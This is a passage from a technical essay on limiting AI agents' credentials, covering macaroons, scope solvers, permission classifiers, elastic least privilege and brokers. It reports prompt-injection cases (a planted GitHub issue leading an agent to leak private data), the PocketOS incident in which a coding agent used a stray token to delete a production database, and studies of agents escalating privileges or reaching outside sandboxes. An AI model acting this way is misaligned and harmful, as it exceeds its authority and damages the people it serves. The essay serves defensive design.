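s3 = HMAC(s2, "operation = read")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "time < 14:10")        the sub-agent's token ends here
```

A macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats in readable form and only the last value of the chain. The build agent has `s2`, so it can compute `s3` and `s4` without contacting anyone. It gives the sub-agent the four caveats and `s4`.

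Suppose the sub-agent tries to get write access. It can delete `operation = read` from its copy, but the shorter list needs a different last value, HMAC(`s2`, "time < 14:10"). The sub-agent doesn't have `s2` and can't compute it from `s4`. Adding `time < 23:00` wouldn't make the key last longer, because the 14:10 limit would still apply.

When a request arrives, the server does three things:

1. It finds *K* from the identifier.
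2. It recomputes the chain over the caveats in order and compares the result with the token's last value.
3. It tests every caveat against the request and refuses unless all of them hold. A caveat the server doesn't recognise counts as false.

A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as a fresh statement from an approval service before a token can be used to delete branches. Whoever adds the caveat creates a new key and includes two encrypted copies of it. The approval service uses one copy to sign its statement and the server uses the other to check it, so the two need no arrangement with each other. The client must tie the statement to the token before sending it, or a malicious server could reuse the statement elsewhere.

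A gateway can check an ordinary API key against a stored hash, but it must store *K* itself to recompute a macaroon's chain. Anyone who copies *K* can create tokens without any caveats, so *K* needs the same protection as an outbound key.

Only a server that has *K* can verify a macaroon. This suits a gateway that issues and checks its own keys, and *AIP* describes macaroons as a good lightweight choice within one trust domain. Across companies, public-key signatures work better because anyone can check them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a chain of signed tokens and uses booking a holiday as an example. A user gives a coordinating agent a $5,000 budget. The coordinator gives a flight agent a $1,500 budget and permission to reserve seats, but not to pay for them. Once the user has approved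 the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the reservation tokens and issues payment tokens for more exact amounts. A booking service follows the chain back to the user and refuses the request if any grant was wider than the one before it.

Checking that each sub-agent's token is narrower than the coordinator's doesn't protect a shared budget. If a coordinator with a $5,000 limit gave four sub-agents $2,000 each, every token would pass the check, but together the sub-agents could spend $8,000. A token has no record of what other tokens have spent, so a payment service or the coordinator's own software has to keep a running total.

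A chain also doesn't determine how much authority a sub-agent should get. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding-agent system in which an agent delegates a subtask and proposes the sub-agent's permissions in the same tool call. If the agent has already read hostile text, it may well propose all the permissions it has. The system therefore sets a ceiling for the entire task before any repository text or tool output reaches the model, and sub-agents can only derive their authority from that ceiling. Sub-agents that run in the same process also need separate stores for their permissions. In the macaroon example, a sub-agent that could read the build agent's memory could take `s2`.

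### Working out what a task needs

One way to set the ceiling on a key's scopes is to start from the agent's plan. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent lists the calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers them.

Choosing scopes for a task is harder than taking the narrowest scope for each call. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, so a scope that is broader than one call needs may be the best choice for three. Scope names can also mislead. Microsoft's `Mail.Read` isn't part of `Mail.ReadWrite`, despite its name. MiniScope ignores the names and treats scope A as narrower than scope B if A opens a subset of the methods B opens. Its solver then minimises a score based on the number of methods that the chosen scopes open.

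Counting methods is a crude measure, since a method that deletes a calendar counts as much as one that reads its colour. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also objects that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two sets of scopes can each be enough without either containing the other. The hierarchy doesn't rank such sets, so the choice between them depends on the measure.

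Still, the solver did better than language models at the same job. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose allowed access to 3 to 12 percent more methods than the solver's, while those from Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, allowed access to up to 2.19 times as many. Zhu and colleagues also checked connectors that companies had already deployed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector offered only read features, which required access to five methods, but it requested access to twelve, including some that change or delete events.

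But the agent writes the plan, and a compromised agent can ask for too many permissions. The alternative is to predict the permissions from the user's request before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this with 600 tasks from Noyan's earlier *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. Each task is labeled with the minimum permissions it needs from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

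Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The model gives each permission a probability, and the system grants a high-risk permission only if its probability is above 0.8, a medium-risk one above 0.6 and a low-risk one above 0.4. A department's role also limits which permissions its tasks may have.

To measure exposure, Noyan counted each high-risk permission as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1. All 15 together make 31 units.

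| Control | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limits alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The baseline in this table is weak because it gives the agent all 15 permissions for every task. For an agent that already has role limits, adding the classifier still removes 78.3 percent of the remaining exposure. The classifier grants an average of 4.9 units per task, of which only about half a unit is unnecessary.

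However, a classifier that granted nothing would score 100 percent on this measure, so the last column of the table is just as important. A figure of 23 percent there means that nearly one task in four fails or needs a person to add a permission. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10 percent of tasks short of permissions and reach a precision of at least 0.90. None of the tested settings met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left 14 percent short at the same thresholds but granted more permissions that the tasks didn't need.

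Better permissions might help more than a better model. Permission to read a database accounted for a third of the unnecessary weighted exposure, partly because it covers both harmless and confidential tables. When Noyan used a fixed list of permitted cases instead of the classifier to decide when to allow external email, the share of tasks left without a permission they needed fell from 21 to 18 percent.

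A language model wrote the test tasks for a fictional company and labelled them from one policy document, and the classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments. An independent expert agreed with nearly all the labels, so they are probably right for that company. But real requests are often vaguer ("same as last week, but for Leeds"), and the tests don't show how the classifier would handle a new department. The classifier's 21 percent also comes from only 100 test tasks, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 14 and 30 percent.

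All the tasks were also legitimate, so the 84.4 percent doesn't measure performance under attack. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if someone poisons the task description. The role limits are then the main remaining barrier, and on their own they remove only 27.9 percent. The classifier's advantage is that it decides before the agent reads any files or web pages. The build system can preserve this advantage by sending a fixed sentence as the task description and leaving the error message in the log. If it pastes the error message into the request, an outsider who writes a failing test can influence which permissions the agent gets.

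Noyan added a third layer that forbids dangerous pairs of capabilities, such as reading a database and making web requests. This layer never had to act on the trained classifier's output. With the classifier switched off, the layer reduced three departments' exposure by 11.5 to 13.6 percent but blocked 6 to 31 percent of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one capability from the forbidden pair. A check during the task would allow that capability and refuse only the other, though Noyan hasn't tested such a check.

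### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and borrows more when it needs them, so the system doesn't need to predict the whole task. The owner limits what the agent can borrow. Every loan has a time limit and uses units from a budget.

Each permission has a weight *w*, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A loan can last at most 60/*w* minutes, so reading gets an hour, writing 20 minutes and administering 6 minutes 40 seconds. While the agent holds its loans, it pays this many units a minute:

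*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

The factor *h* rises with each request and then decays, with a half-life of 30 minutes in the example below. A burst of requests therefore quickly becomes expensive.

The factor *s* depends on forbidden combinations. The main one is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside, because an agent with all three can leak secrets if a stranger instructs it to. If *φ* is the fraction of a combination already present, *s* = 1/(1 − *φ*). With one of the three present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system never grants the third. It also records what a session has accessed, so an agent that has read private code still counts as holding sensitive data after it returns the permission.

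The budget refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. If it reaches zero, the agent loses all its loans at once. This gives a limit on borrowed authority over time. Let *e*(*t*) be the total weight of the agent's loans at time *t*, *b* the budget at the start and *r* the refill rate. Then

∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* ≤ *b* + *r*(*t*₁ − *t*₀) + any extra units the owner approved

With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the agent can spend at most 900 units in one hour. That is enough for write access to five repositories for the whole hour, although *s* and *h* usually make the agent run out sooner. The limit holds whatever the model does, but only if every credential the agent can use comes through the system. A forgotten token in a settings file uses none of the budget and has no time limit. Slow revocation also adds to the total.

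Parkinson and colleagues work through an example of a build failure. The user maintains a public repository, and the agent's baseline includes reading the repository's public issues, which count as untrusted input. At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix the build.

1. The agent borrows read access to the code. With one of the three dangerous properties present, *s* is 1.5, so this costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. It finds the cause in six minutes and has spent 9 units.
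2. At minute 46 it borrows write access. Writing to a public repository is a channel to the outside, so *s* rises to 3. The earlier request raises *h* for the new loan to about 1.22. The rate is now 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
3. At minute 52 it has pushed the fix and returns both permissions. The second six minutes cost 84 units, which makes 93 in total.

Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 20 × 3 × (1 + 3) = 240 units. An agent that borrowed both at minute 40 and returned them at minute 52 would have used 144. Returning the permissions early therefore saves 96 units, and reading first saves another 51.

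These figures come from a short simulation with no real agents and with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible. Parkinson and colleagues warn against reading it as an empirical result. The central open question is whether agents would respond to the prices. There is a little evidence that they might, though it comes from the same researchers' separate test of privilege labels, which had no prices attached. The labels reduced needless use of powerful tools, whereas equally long notes about response times did not.

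In a second simulated task, a public issue contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository a minute. It gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and loses access to all eight about ten minutes later. It tries to publish twice, the second time after losing access to the private code, and both attempts fail because they would complete the forbidden combination. So the ban on combinations prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much the agent can read. The agent has access to each of the eight repositories for at least eleven minutes, which would be enough time to copy it.

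The same ban stops a developer who has a legitimate reason to move private code into a public project. Starting a new session doesn't help, since the new session would have to read the private code too. The owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted process has to clean the code and hand it over.

### A broker that holds the outside key

Limiting an agent's access to 20 minutes is hard with GitHub's own tokens, since even an installation token for a GitHub App lasts an hour. The system has to revoke the token early or put a broker between the agent and GitHub. A broker is a program that holds the token and makes permitted calls for the agent, so the agent never receives the token.

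MiniScope works this way:

1. The agent submits its plan, and the solver works out the scopes. If they go beyond what the user has already granted, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them always, once or for this session.
2. The agent receives a session token that works only at MiniScope.
3. It attaches this token to each tool call.
4. MiniScope checks the call against the session's permissions. If they cover the call, it replaces the session token with the user's real credential and forwards the call to the service.
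5. The service's reply goes back to the agent. When the session ends, its permissions end too, except those the user allowed always.

Checking and forwarding added 1 to 6 percent to the time a task took, not counting the time users spent on prompts.

Anthropic runs a broker for the web version of Claude Code. Each session runs in a sandbox that contains no GitHub token. When the agent pushes code, the git program in the sandbox sends a special credential to a proxy. The proxy verifies this credential and inspects the push, for instance to confirm that it goes only to the session's branch. Then it attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

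A broker prevents theft of the outside service's key. Even if an injected instruction makes the agent print every file and environment variable in its sandbox, the output won't include the GitHub token. It might include the session token, so the broker should accept that token only from that sandbox. The broker can also enforce limits that the outside service doesn't offer, such as access that expires after 20 minutes or separate permissions for each sub-agent.

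Hiding a token from an agent doesn't prevent the agent from misusing it through the broker. *Authenticate command-line tools*, from Docker, a company whose tools run programs in isolated containers, explains that Docker's sandbox never stores the GitHub token in plain text, but that the agent can still use GitHub's interface just as it could from the user's own machine. If that token can delete a repository, a compromised agent may be able to do so without seeing the token.

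How much misuse gets through depends on what the broker checks. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete it. Reading the email required only read access, so the deletion triggers a new permission prompt, which the user can refuse. But if the user had chosen "always allow" for full mailbox access a week earlier, MiniScope would let the deletion through. It also doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted tool with different arguments, such as sending the reply to an attacker. Anthropic's branch check does cover an argument and keeps the agent away from the release branch, but the agent can still push a back door to the branch it is allowed to use.

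Finer checks require the broker to interpret each service's requests, so every new service adds code to write and maintain. The broker also holds many keys in one place, so an intruder who takes it over gets all of them. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend running the broker as a separate process and giving the same message for every refusal, so that a manipulated agent can't use the refusals to work out the rules. MCP's refusals, by contrast, name the missing scope. This seems better for most gateways, because an honest agent needs the scope's name to request it, and scope names are rarely secret.

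For the nightly build, the broker could hold the GitHub token and give the build agent a session that permits only two calls, reading the code of one repository and opening an issue there. A log-reading sub-agent would get a session with no GitHub calls. Neither agent could delete a branch or copy the token. But the build agent could still follow the malicious test's instruction to put the project's passwords in a public issue, because that requires only permission to open one. The broker would have to examine the issue's text or hold it for a person to read. The surest protection is to keep the passwords out of the agent's reach.

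## How far a compromised agent or client can get

The project with the nightly build has four clients, each with its own gateway key. The wall dashboard can read, the build system can execute, the on-call phone can approve, and the script that deploys new settings has admin access. An attacker could copy one of these keys, take over the client that holds it, or manipulate an agent that uses it. The table assumes that the gateway's scope checks all work.

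| Right | Stolen key | Client taken over | Manipulated agent with the key | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy logs and transcripts, including any passwords in them | Also show the team false information | Send what it reads to an outsider, if it has a way to send | Hide transcripts and keep secrets out of tool output |
| Execute | Give the build agent tasks and use all its tools | Also alter the build results that people see | Pass the attacker's instructions to other agents | Limit the key to one agent with few tools |
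| Approve | Approve harmful actions that an agent proposes | Also change the description that the approver reads | Approve its own requests | Keep the key away from agents and require a signature for each action |
| Admin | Create keys and switch off approvals | Also alter the script for later deployments | Do the same within seconds | Require a person's second check for every new key |

A stolen approve key does little harm by itself. Without an execute key, the thief has to wait for an agent to propose something harmful, or get one to.

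Outbound keys can also give an outsider control of an agent. *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (Zorz, 2026) describes a lab test by the security company Darktrace. Using stolen keys for Anthropic's models, Darktrace steered a coding agent through its stored memory and got a 1 GB file out through Anthropic's own interface. The agent needs that connection to work, so blocking it at the firewall would also disable the agent. A model provider's key is therefore more than a billing risk, and operators should protect it like any other key.

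### Admin removes the other limits

A thief who copies the settings script's 15-minute admin key can use it to create a second key that never expires, then turn off approvals and give the build agent more tools.

A gateway could require a new key to expire no later than the key that created it, much as a macaroon's holder can only add restrictions. The thief's new key would then stop working within 15 minutes. The settings script could no longer create 30-day keys, so a person would have to create them after a second check.

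An intruder with an admin key can leave behind more than new keys. In OpenClaw, the admin scope also covers settings and updates, and plugins run with the gateway's own rights. After someone steals an admin key, the operator should therefore reinstall the gateway from a trusted copy and restore the settings from before the theft. They should also replace the outbound credentials, which the intruder may have decrypted.

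### Resources multiplied by time

A simple way to compare keys is to multiply the number of resources a key can reach by the time for which it works. For GitHub tokens, this gives a number of repository-hours:

| Token reaches | Works for 90 days | Works for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 repositories | 108,000 | 50 |
| One repository | 2,160 | 1 |

Shortening the token's life from 90 days to an hour divides the total by 2,160, while restricting the token to one repository instead of 50 divides it by only 50. The shorter life helps against a thief who finds the token later, but it isn't always more valuable, because a manipulated agent can reach all 50 repositories even if the token has only an hour left.

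The calculation also shows the benefit of issuing tokens only when an agent needs them. If the build agent has access to one repository for two hours a night, that adds up to 60 repository-hours in a 30-day month, compared with 720 for a permanent token.

Identities often have many permissions that could be removed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1 percent of their permissions.

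Repository-hours measure exposure, not harm. An hour of access to a public game counts the same as an hour of access to a bank's source code. Giving more weight to powerful permissions, as elastic least privilege does, partly corrects this. But weights don't account for speed, and an agent may need only one call to delete a database or publish a password. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their own budget "limits exposure rather than harm", and recommend either forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each use.

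An agent can cause a disaster even when its total access is low. In the PocketOS case, an agent caused one with nine seconds of access to a single storage volume, or 0.0025 volume-hours.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

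The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes, it found a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It then looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains with Railway's command-line tool, and didn't know it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request with the token, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. That also deleted the backups, which Railway stored in the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

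On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed this would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands nobody had requested. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane reports that the rule was consistent with both Cursor's and PocketOS's instructions.

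Some later accounts mistakenly call the Railway token an AWS key. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to Friday, 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has the correct date.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

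Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS has all its data back. It also explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters, and that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

Railway has since given users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the API, which used to take effect immediately. The dashboard already allowed this. Railway now also delays the deletion of backups, and it plans to make it clearer how much access each type of token gives.

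### Which controls would have helped PocketOS

A narrower scope would have prevented the deletion, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered one. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every token was "effectively root". According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and PocketOS ended up with the broadest kind.

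Each of them is partly right. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one environment of one project. An environment token for staging couldn't have touched production. But these token types limit only where a token works, not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage its production domains, a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume. PocketOS needed a scope that allowed only domain changes.

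Railway does check the type of action for some tokens. According to a reply in a forum thread started by brezzy1337, an OAuth token needs an admin scope to delete a service, but Railway doesn't apply this check to personal API tokens.

Narrow tokens also have to work for ordinary tasks, or people will replace them with broader ones. In another Railway forum thread, *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, a user reports that environment tokens fail for some changes to a service's configuration and recommends a workspace token instead. In August, the cloud platform Qovery (2026) introduced tokens that users can limit to specific actions, explaining that roles that allow modifying an environment often allow deleting it too.

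A short expiry might have helped. A one-hour token would have lasted long enough for a domain change and would probably have expired before the agent found it, but a 90-day token might still have worked.

Revocation wouldn't have helped, however fast it was. Nobody knew that the agent had the token until the database was gone.

Delayed deletion would have saved the data even with the broad token. PocketOS would have had an outage until someone undid the deletion, but it would not have lost bookings. Delayed deletion also doesn't require predicting which token an agent will find. It is weaker against an attacker, who can copy the data before deleting it. It also fails if the same token can skip the delay, so permanent deletion should require a separate permission from ordinary deletion.

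Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name doesn't meet that condition, because an agent can do it too. Approval by text message does, as long as the agent can't read the messages.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. These are good precautions, but Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that an agent can't "go rogue". An agent can still misuse one of the fixed tools, or ignore the MCP server and call the API directly if it finds an old token on the disk, as PocketOS's agent did.

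### How agents respond to obstacles

When PocketOS's agent ran into an obstacle, it sought more power than its task required. ToolPrivBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures a milder form of this tendency. Six of the eleven agents tested chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of the 544 scenarios.

Models chose over-privileged tools especially often in infrastructure tasks, such as those involving servers and deployments. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v3.2 did so in 46 percent of these tasks, compared with 25 to 35 percent in the other seven fields. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so in 7 percent of infrastructure tasks and never in business or education. Rates also varied with the kind of excess privilege. Qwen3.5-397B bypassed a safeguard in 46 percent of the scenarios where it had that option, but affected more users or systems than necessary in only 13 percent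 of the scenarios where it could do that.

The later test of privilege labels by Parkinson and colleagues shows that much of this behavior was a reaction to tool faults. When every tool worked, Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8 percent of scenarios. When each ordinary tool failed on its first call, the model switched to a high-privilege tool too early in 57 percent of scenarios, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt.

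Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. PocketOS would have been much better off if its agent had done the same. The drawback of this caution is that the model completed only 20 percent of the tasks.

The exact rates aren't very stable. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 56 percent in the original study and 13 percent in the later one, which used the same scenarios. Both studies also simulated the tools, and neither gave the agents a stray token to find.

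Even a reliably low rate of switching too early wouldn't replace a narrow key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched too early in 1.5 percent of the scenarios in the later study. An agent with that rate that met 50 such faults in a month would have about a 53 percent chance of making at least one needless high-privilege call, assuming each fault carried the same independent risk. Such a call always fails if the agent's key doesn't include the permission.

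### The GitHub demonstration

An attacker can also direct an agent to use access that its task doesn't require. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), using the attack mentioned earlier in which an agent published its user's private data.

The user in the demonstration had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. Anyone on GitHub can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one with hidden instructions for agents. The user then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it into a public proposal to change the game. The information included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

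All the tools in the demonstration worked as intended. Invariant Labs says the problem wasn't in the code of GitHub's tool server, so GitHub couldn't fix it alone. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but the researchers note that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

A token limited to the public repository would have contained the attack. The agent might still have tried to follow the instructions in the planted issue, but GitHub would have refused its requests for the private repositories, and anything it could still copy from GitHub was already public.

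Invariant Labs agrees that agents should have access only to the repositories they need, but considers ordinary token permissions too rigid. It recommends a rule, enforced by its own product, that limits an agent to one repository per session. Users could then keep one broad token and switch repositories between sessions. The rule would also have stopped this attack, but only if every call went through the product. An agent that found the broad token could bypass the rule by calling GitHub directly. GitHub enforces a narrow token's limits wherever the call comes from.

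### Harm within the permitted scope

A key with exactly the right scopes still permits harmful uses of those scopes. If PocketOS's token had covered only domains, the agent couldn't have deleted the database, but it could still have removed the domain that customers used to reach the software.

The best defense is to limit the arguments as well as the action. For example, a domain token for staging could work only for addresses that end in a test domain. For production, the gateway could let the agent add domains but hold each removal for approval. Where neither is practical, the service should at least make the change easy to undo.

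### Data an agent has already read

Taking away an agent's access to a file doesn't remove the contents from the agent's context. An agent that reads a customer list at noon can still post it at one o'clock, after its read permission has expired.

Elastic least privilege deals with this by recording what a session has accessed, but Parkinson and colleagues point out that the record doesn't cover data passed to an unrelated agent. If one agent saves a summary of the customer list in a shared folder, another agent with a clean record might read and publish it. The gateway therefore has to label the files that agents write, or keep sessions with sensitive data out of shared folders.

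### Harmless scopes that are dangerous together

The GitHub demonstration relied on combining private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Elastic least privilege forbids this combination, which Willison (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the "lethal trifecta". An administrator who reviews scopes one at a time could reasonably approve all three.

The remedy is to check the combination of abilities and refuse whichever one would complete it. For work that needs all three, an operator can use two agents. One reads the public issues and has no access to private code. It can pass on only an issue number and a category from a fixed list, such as "build failure". The other reads the private code but never sees the strangers' text, and a person must check anything it writes before it can publish. This is slower, and the second agent may lack details from the original issue.

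The check depends on each tool being labelled correctly. Parkinson and colleagues warn that if a tool were wrongly labelled as having no external channel, the check would let the dangerous combination through. Web search is easy to mislabel because it looks like a way to read, but an agent can send a password to another company by including it in the search terms.

### Other keys within reach

The scopes on an agent's own key don't limit any other keys it finds. If *T*(*a*) is again everything agent *a* can do with its tools and their credentials, and *P*(*k*) is everything that key *k* permits, then an agent that can read keys *k*₁ to *k*ₘ can do

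*T*(*a*) ∪ *P*(*k*₁) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*k*ₘ)

as long as it can also contact the services that accept those keys. PocketOS's agent had a task in staging, but the stray token added the company's whole Railway account to this union.

Exposed keys are becoming more common. GitGuardian's count of new secrets in public GitHub code rose 34 percent in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *The Credential Layer Is Expanding Faster Than Security Teams Can See It* (2026). That count excludes private repositories and the files on developers' machines, where coding agents often work.

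In Anthropic's tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple mitigations reduced this by up to 96 percent. One was to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model, which takes an operator almost no effort.

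The two sets of results use different measures, so they don't contradict each other. Both tests had something useful planted outside the sandbox, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower. But even at a rate far below 3 percent, an agent that runs thousands of tasks would still find and use some stray keys.

The most reliable defence is to leave no keys where the agent can read them. An operator can run the agent under its own account or on a separate machine, with a broker holding the outbound keys, and allow connections only to the services the task needs. Before giving an agent access to an existing folder, the operator should scan the folder for keys and remove them, including any that the scanner can't confirm as working. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that teams miss 46 percent of critical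 secrets if they consider only whether a secret still works.
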